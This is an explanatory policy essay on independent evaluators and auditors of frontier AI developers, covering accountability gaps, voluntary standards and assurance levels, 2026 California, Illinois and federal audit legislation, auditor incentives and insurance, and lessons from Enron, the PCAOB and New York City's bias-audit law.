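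An evaluator would do better to publish its reassuring results than to hold them back, because if it held them back, people would soon have no reason to believe its alarming ones. Many evaluators believe that nobody could regret hearing the facts. A critic answers that a minister who hears that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may relax, lose a year and regret it later, so it would be kinder to tell her mainly the things that would make her act. To address this risk, the evaluator could publish the result and add how quickly new models are likely to make it out of date.

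The campaigners are right that evaluators still lack the power to stop a release. Their claim that evaluators crowd out laws is less convincing, because donors who paid for tests might not have paid for a campaign, and the campaign might have failed. Evaluators who have to get along with developers may plausibly become unwilling over time to support rules the developers dislike, but the campaigners haven't shown that this has changed a vote on any bill. At least one of the campaigners also has an interest in the argument, as an adviser to a campaign group that could use the same donors' money.

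### What outside groups have given to regulators

Defenders of evaluators can also cite direct help, such as METR's technical assistance to the European AI Office. The EU's demand for external evaluation could not be met if no external evaluators existed. The US government's large study of racial differences in face recognition came after *Gender Shades*.

People have also moved from outside groups into government. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. A regulator starting from nothing has to learn which tests are misleading and which company documents to ask for, and it can learn this much faster from someone who has already made the mistakes.

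This help is real, but it isn't evidence that the rules are stronger than they would have been without it. A regulator that borrows its methods from outside groups may also copy their blind spots. If evaluators mostly test for weapons and loss of control, the officials they train will know most about those dangers and may write rules about them first.

### How to tell displacement from preparation

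A group that prepares the way for a regulator can look much like one that takes the regulator's place, because both test models, publish reports and advise ministers. The difference shows over time, mostly in what happens when someone else tries to take over part of the work.

| What to watch | Suggests displacement | Suggests preparation |
|---|---|---|
| A bill would make the checks compulsory | The group or its partners cite the voluntary checks as a reason to wait | They support the bill and explain how to make it work |
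| A public institute asks for access | It gets less than private groups do | It gets at least as much |
| A regulator wants to repeat a test | The method is confidential | The regulator can run it alone |
| A new evaluator applies for work | It has to accept worse terms, or never gets an answer | It gets the same terms and some of the jobs |
| Affected people complain about a harm nobody tested | The group says it is outside its remit and leaves it there | The complaint changes what somebody tests next |

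The first of these is the most telling, because a group can lose some of its influence by supporting a law, and a company can lose some of its freedom. Supporting regulation in general risks very little. A bill that demands more than the company already does is a better test, especially if the company's lobbyists could weaken it in private.

For the White House Accord, that test could come early in 2027. The signatories' board committees are due to meet by the end of January, the month the new Congress begins work. The companies can present their auditors to Congress as a model for a law that covers everyone, or as proof that no law is needed.

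## Holding the overseer to account

Whether outside audits of AI become compulsory or stay voluntary, somebody has to check the auditors. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as the duty of a person or group (the "actor") to explain its conduct to another (the "forum") that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Bovens uses this narrow definition because he wants to establish where accountability is lacking.

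By this definition, a group that publishes its methods has explained itself, but it is accountable only if somebody examines those methods and can act on what they find.

| Group | Who hears its explanation | Who can question and judge it | Who can impose consequences | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvited auditor (The Midas Project) | Anyone who reads its reports | The company, journalists, other researchers | Donors; courts, if it breaks the law | Anyone whose job is to check it, and a penalty for work that is careless but legal |
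| Embedded evaluator (METR at Anthropic) | The developer in full, the public in part | The developer, with the evidence; readers, without most of it | The developer, by ending access; donors | A forum that sees the evidence and is not the company under examination |
| Commercial tester (Irregular) | Its clients | Its clients | Clients; victims, if they sue | A say for bystanders and the public |
| Advisory panel (OpenAI's council on well-being) | The company | The company | The company, by closing the panel | A forum outside the company, and often a public record of the advice |

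The embedded evaluator's main judge is the company she examines, because the developer can best tell whether she read the evidence correctly and can also end her work. Irregular's case shows a different gap in accountability. Its clients stayed with it after its tests reached real companies, and the companies it harmed had no say in that decision.

### Eight tools, from weakest to strongest

| Tool | What it catches | What it misses |
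|---|---|---|
| Published methods and corrections | Errors and exaggerations that a reader can see | Errors in confidential evidence |
| Right of reply | Factual mistakes that hurt the company | Mistakes that flatter the company |
| Replication by another team | Flukes and invented results | Errors that both teams make |
| Register of interests | Hidden ties | Known ties that still influence judgement |
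| Common standards | Tests too short or restricted to find much | Poor work under good conditions |
| Accreditation | Unqualified staff, missing procedures | Poor work by qualified staff |
| Liability and insurance | Carelessness that harms an identifiable victim | Harm nobody can trace to the auditor, and losses above the insured amount |
| Licensing with a public supervisor | Repeated bad work, even if the client likes it | Whatever the supervisor doesn't inspect |

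An outside group can adopt the first two by itself. The right of reply can bias a report in the company's favour. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, five that make the company look worse than it is and five that make it look better. The company will probably point out the first five and may keep quiet about the rest. If it does, all the remaining errors favour the company. To prevent this, the group could also show the draft to a critic of the company who accepts the same confidentiality rules.

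Replication takes more work than repeating a test once, because a model's answer can change by chance, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out. Suppose one team reports 12 failures in 50 runs and another reports 7 in 50. If the true failure rate is the same for both, chance will produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so the second result is no reason to accuse anyone. If the teams had found 120 and 70 failures in 500 runs each, chance would be a very poor explanation.

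### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and openness of an outside evaluation. It is most useful to small evaluators in negotiations, because they can cite a published standard rather than their own preference when they ask for enough time. But nobody enforces it. When OpenAI gave SecureBio only four days with GPT-6 Astra, readers could use AEF-1 to see how far that fell short, but the standard didn't get SecureBio more time.

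AEF-1 deals with the conditions under which auditors work, while Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) that rate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, she takes less for granted and examines the whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI.

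- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The paper recommends it as a starting point for advanced AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived her about anything important.

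The Hugging Face investigation shows how the levels differ in practice. Once the investigators could check for themselves how complete OpenAI's transcripts were, they had to trust OpenAI less.

The paper also proposes that each finding state the assumptions it rests on and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. This suits AI well because a developer can change a model the day after an audit.

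A scale like this rates the audit, not the company. A developer could truthfully advertise that it had undergone an AAL-2 audit even if the auditor's conclusions were unfavorable, and many customers would mistake the level for a safety grade. An auditor can guard against this by requiring the developer to quote the level and the conclusions together.

### How the role is getting a mandate

In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws on AI audits, and two members of Congress introduced a federal bill. The table draws on the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It relies on BillTrack50 and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) for the federal bill.

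| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must developers have an audit? | Who may audit | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; not yet operating | No | Auditors that the state designates as expert, called independent verification organisations | The developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result |
| California AB 1405 | Signed the same day; compulsory registration from 2029 | No | Registered auditors | Left to the auditor and client |
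| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year, for large developers | An independent third party competent in frontier AI safety | The developer; the fee may not depend on the result |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House; under revision | Yes, every year, for large developers; the largest also need ongoing assessment | Independent auditors; licensed verification organisations for the ongoing assessment | The developer |

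**California.** The two Californian laws regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. SB 813 still gives developers a reason to hire one, because having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if somebody sues over harm from their AI system. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have let courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

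AB 1405 creates the forum that most outside groups now lack. Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct to a state agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years.

The rules on changing jobs are weaker. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Under the enacted law, a person who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them only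 from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

The registration rule covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of a model's hacking skills probably falls outside it. It is less clear whether the rule covers a watchdog such as The Midas Project. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, which suggests that a group acting on its own initiative is exempt. But AB 1405 forbids any unregistered person to conduct a covered audit, and a company might use that against a critic. A watchdog should ask the agency for a clear answer before 2029.

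Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to move faster nine days after he signed the laws. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations. The register must also open in 2027, though Mondaq gives both May and December as the deadline. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verification organisations inside AI companies and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

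Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require these audits. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Wilson Sonsini, a developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published material. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and must send the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

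The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows the safety framework that the law requires it to write. The law lists topics the framework must cover, but the developer largely decides how demanding its commitments are. A company with vague commitments could therefore pass more easily than one with strict ones. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

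According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No single set of standards is generally accepted for frontier AI. Besides AEF-1, there is guidance from the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum (*Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*), and from a group of ten mostly national public bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). An auditor could choose whichever is easiest for her client to meet.

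Investors have seen the result in ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, 2022) found that six agencies' ratings had an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with over 0.9 for credit ratings. More than half of the disagreement arose because agencies measured the same thing in different ways. The same company could therefore get a good rating from one agency and a bad rating from another.

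**The FRONTIER Act.** The federal bill would both require audits and license some of the auditors, which the two states do separately. An annual audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. More importantly, for the very largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would also assess whether the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, puts the threshold for that group at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

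An under secretary at the Department of Commerce would license and supervise the verifiers, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, about 7% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared by the end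 of the month. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, somebody will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the government to do the testing itself. Under a bill he introduced in November, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, and could generally release them only after following its recommendations. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his argument that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is right that they lack the capacity at present, but the government would have to hire from the same few hundred specialists.

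### Who is writing the rules

Many of the people who write these rules would work under them or benefit from them. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes frontier AI auditing, and some of his 47 co-authors work for evaluators that would do the audits. Others work for Fathom, which advocates licensed verifiers, or for the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain from a market for AI insurance. According to the paper, being an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim in it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill.

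Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both Californian laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that different states would set different standards. The California Chamber of Commerce warned that a register without clear standards "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on AB 1405. The warning is sound, though the Chamber's members may simply dislike regulation. A registration number on an advertisement looks like a mark of quality, even if the state has checked little more than the auditor's paperwork.

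It makes sense for evaluators to write the first draft of the rules, because few other people know how long a test needs or which company records reveal a problem. Some of the rules they have written also go against their own interests. Brundage and colleagues ask for compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and for a public-private "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

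But even sincere evaluators are likely to overlook some things. They will probably notice when a developer gives them too little access, but be slower to notice when a rule keeps out newcomers or ignores a harm they don't study. Under SB 813, the working groups that help write the criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law guarantees no seats for people AI systems might harm, and the agency is to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate".

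When Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, it required that exactly two of the five members be accountants. This gave the board the expertise it needed without giving accountants a majority. California could apply the same principle to its working groups by reserving a majority of seats for people who neither build nor audit AI.

### Referees and insurers

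All four measures let a developer choose its auditor, and the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this kind of arrangement a key design flaw. A ban on fees that depend on the result helps only a little, because an auditor paid a fixed fee this year can still fear losing next year's contract. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became much more truthful when the factories no longer chose and paid them, though other rules changed at the same time.

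Fathom replies that the government would hold verifiers to one public standard and could take away their licences, and that competition would make them improve their methods. But verifiers would compete to give buyers what they want, and the buyers are the developers. Whether the threat of losing a licence deters leniency depends largely on how often the supervisor would catch it. Suppose leniency keeps a client worth $5 million a year, and losing the licence would cost $50 million. If the supervisor has a 5% chance a year of catching the verifier, the expected loss is $2.5 million a year, so leniency is more profitable. Honesty becomes more profitable only when the chance exceeds 10%. A licence therefore achieves little unless the supervisor regularly inspects the verifiers' work.

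The Institute for Law and AI instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Developers would still pay the companies that assess them, but an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to assess developers carefully, charge careless ones more, and refuse to cover the worst.

This is a real advantage for accidents of moderate size. It works much less well for catastrophes, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. Suppose the limit is $1 billion and a model has two faults:

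| | Yearly chance | Damage | Expected yearly loss to society | Expected yearly loss to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Fault B | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | $1 million |

Fault B is 20 times worse for society, but the insurer would lose five times as much from fault A, so it would sensibly concentrate on A. A policy with a higher limit would narrow the gap, if any insurer would sell one. Insurers also need past losses to set a price, and there are few from AI. Brundage and colleagues mention that some insurers have been asking regulators to settle whether they may exclude AI risks, so insurers may want less of this business.

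Supporters can answer that governments have dealt with a similar problem before. American nuclear plant owners have to buy private insurance and share any accident costs above their coverage, up to a legal cap. If AI developers had to share losses similarly, each would have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But the government also inspects nuclear plants, so it would be odd to copy only the insurance. Insurance and licensing would probably work better together, with insurers covering ordinary accidents and a public supervisor concentrating on catastrophic ones.

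### What changed after Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen would have risked a great deal of consulting income by being strict. Auditing firms at the time reviewed each other's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review around when Enron collapsed. Peer reviews failed to expose the problem, which should worry AI evaluators because their field is so small.

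The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit public companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year. Fees on public companies and brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget and rules. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are being checked, now hire the auditor.

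Companies still pay their own auditors, so the American experience offers some evidence on whether inspection can make up for that conflict of interest. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign audit firms that the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments kept inspectors out. The firms open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and had clients that manipulated their earnings less. These are indirect signs of quality, but they suggest even the possibility of an inspection improves an auditor's work.

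Inspection didn't make auditing reliable. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, though they pick risky audits, so the average audit is presumably better. The supervisor can be compromised too. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty.

Two of these reforms would be easy to apply to AI. Congress or a state could bar auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit, which would rule out an arrangement like Accenture's with Anthropic. It could also require independent directors to choose the auditor. The White House Accord already calls for a board committee that receives the auditors' reports, and companies could have that committee choose the auditor without waiting for a law.

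Strict supervision is harder to copy because it drives some auditors out. More than 600 small firms stopped auditing American public companies in the years around the reform. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that the firms that left had done worse work on average than those that stayed, so investors probably lost little. In AI, so few teams can do some tests that losing one could leave a danger unexamined. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have anticipated this, since the Act would require the Government Accountability Office to review the market for assessors every year.

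### A mandate that few employers followed

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, shows how little a mandate can achieve on its own. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among applicants must get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7.

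For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18, or just under 5%, and the notices that applicants should receive from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have interpreted the rule in its own favour, or may be ignoring it. An outsider can't tell which, and the title refers to this uncertainty.

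Employers have a financial incentive not to publish their results. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. The law sets no pass mark, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 may therefore invite a lawsuit that costs far more than the fine.

The city has relied mainly on complaints, although rejected applicants seldom know that software assessed them. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement ineffective. The responsible department had received two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's helpline,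 and its operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The city appears to have announced no fines by then.

Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave a company much less room to decide that the law doesn't apply, and the state will publish a list of the developers that register. From 2028 anyone can compare that list with the published audits and see which developers don't have one. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the audits are any good, since the law, as Morrison Foerster describes it, creates no public body to inspect the auditors' work.
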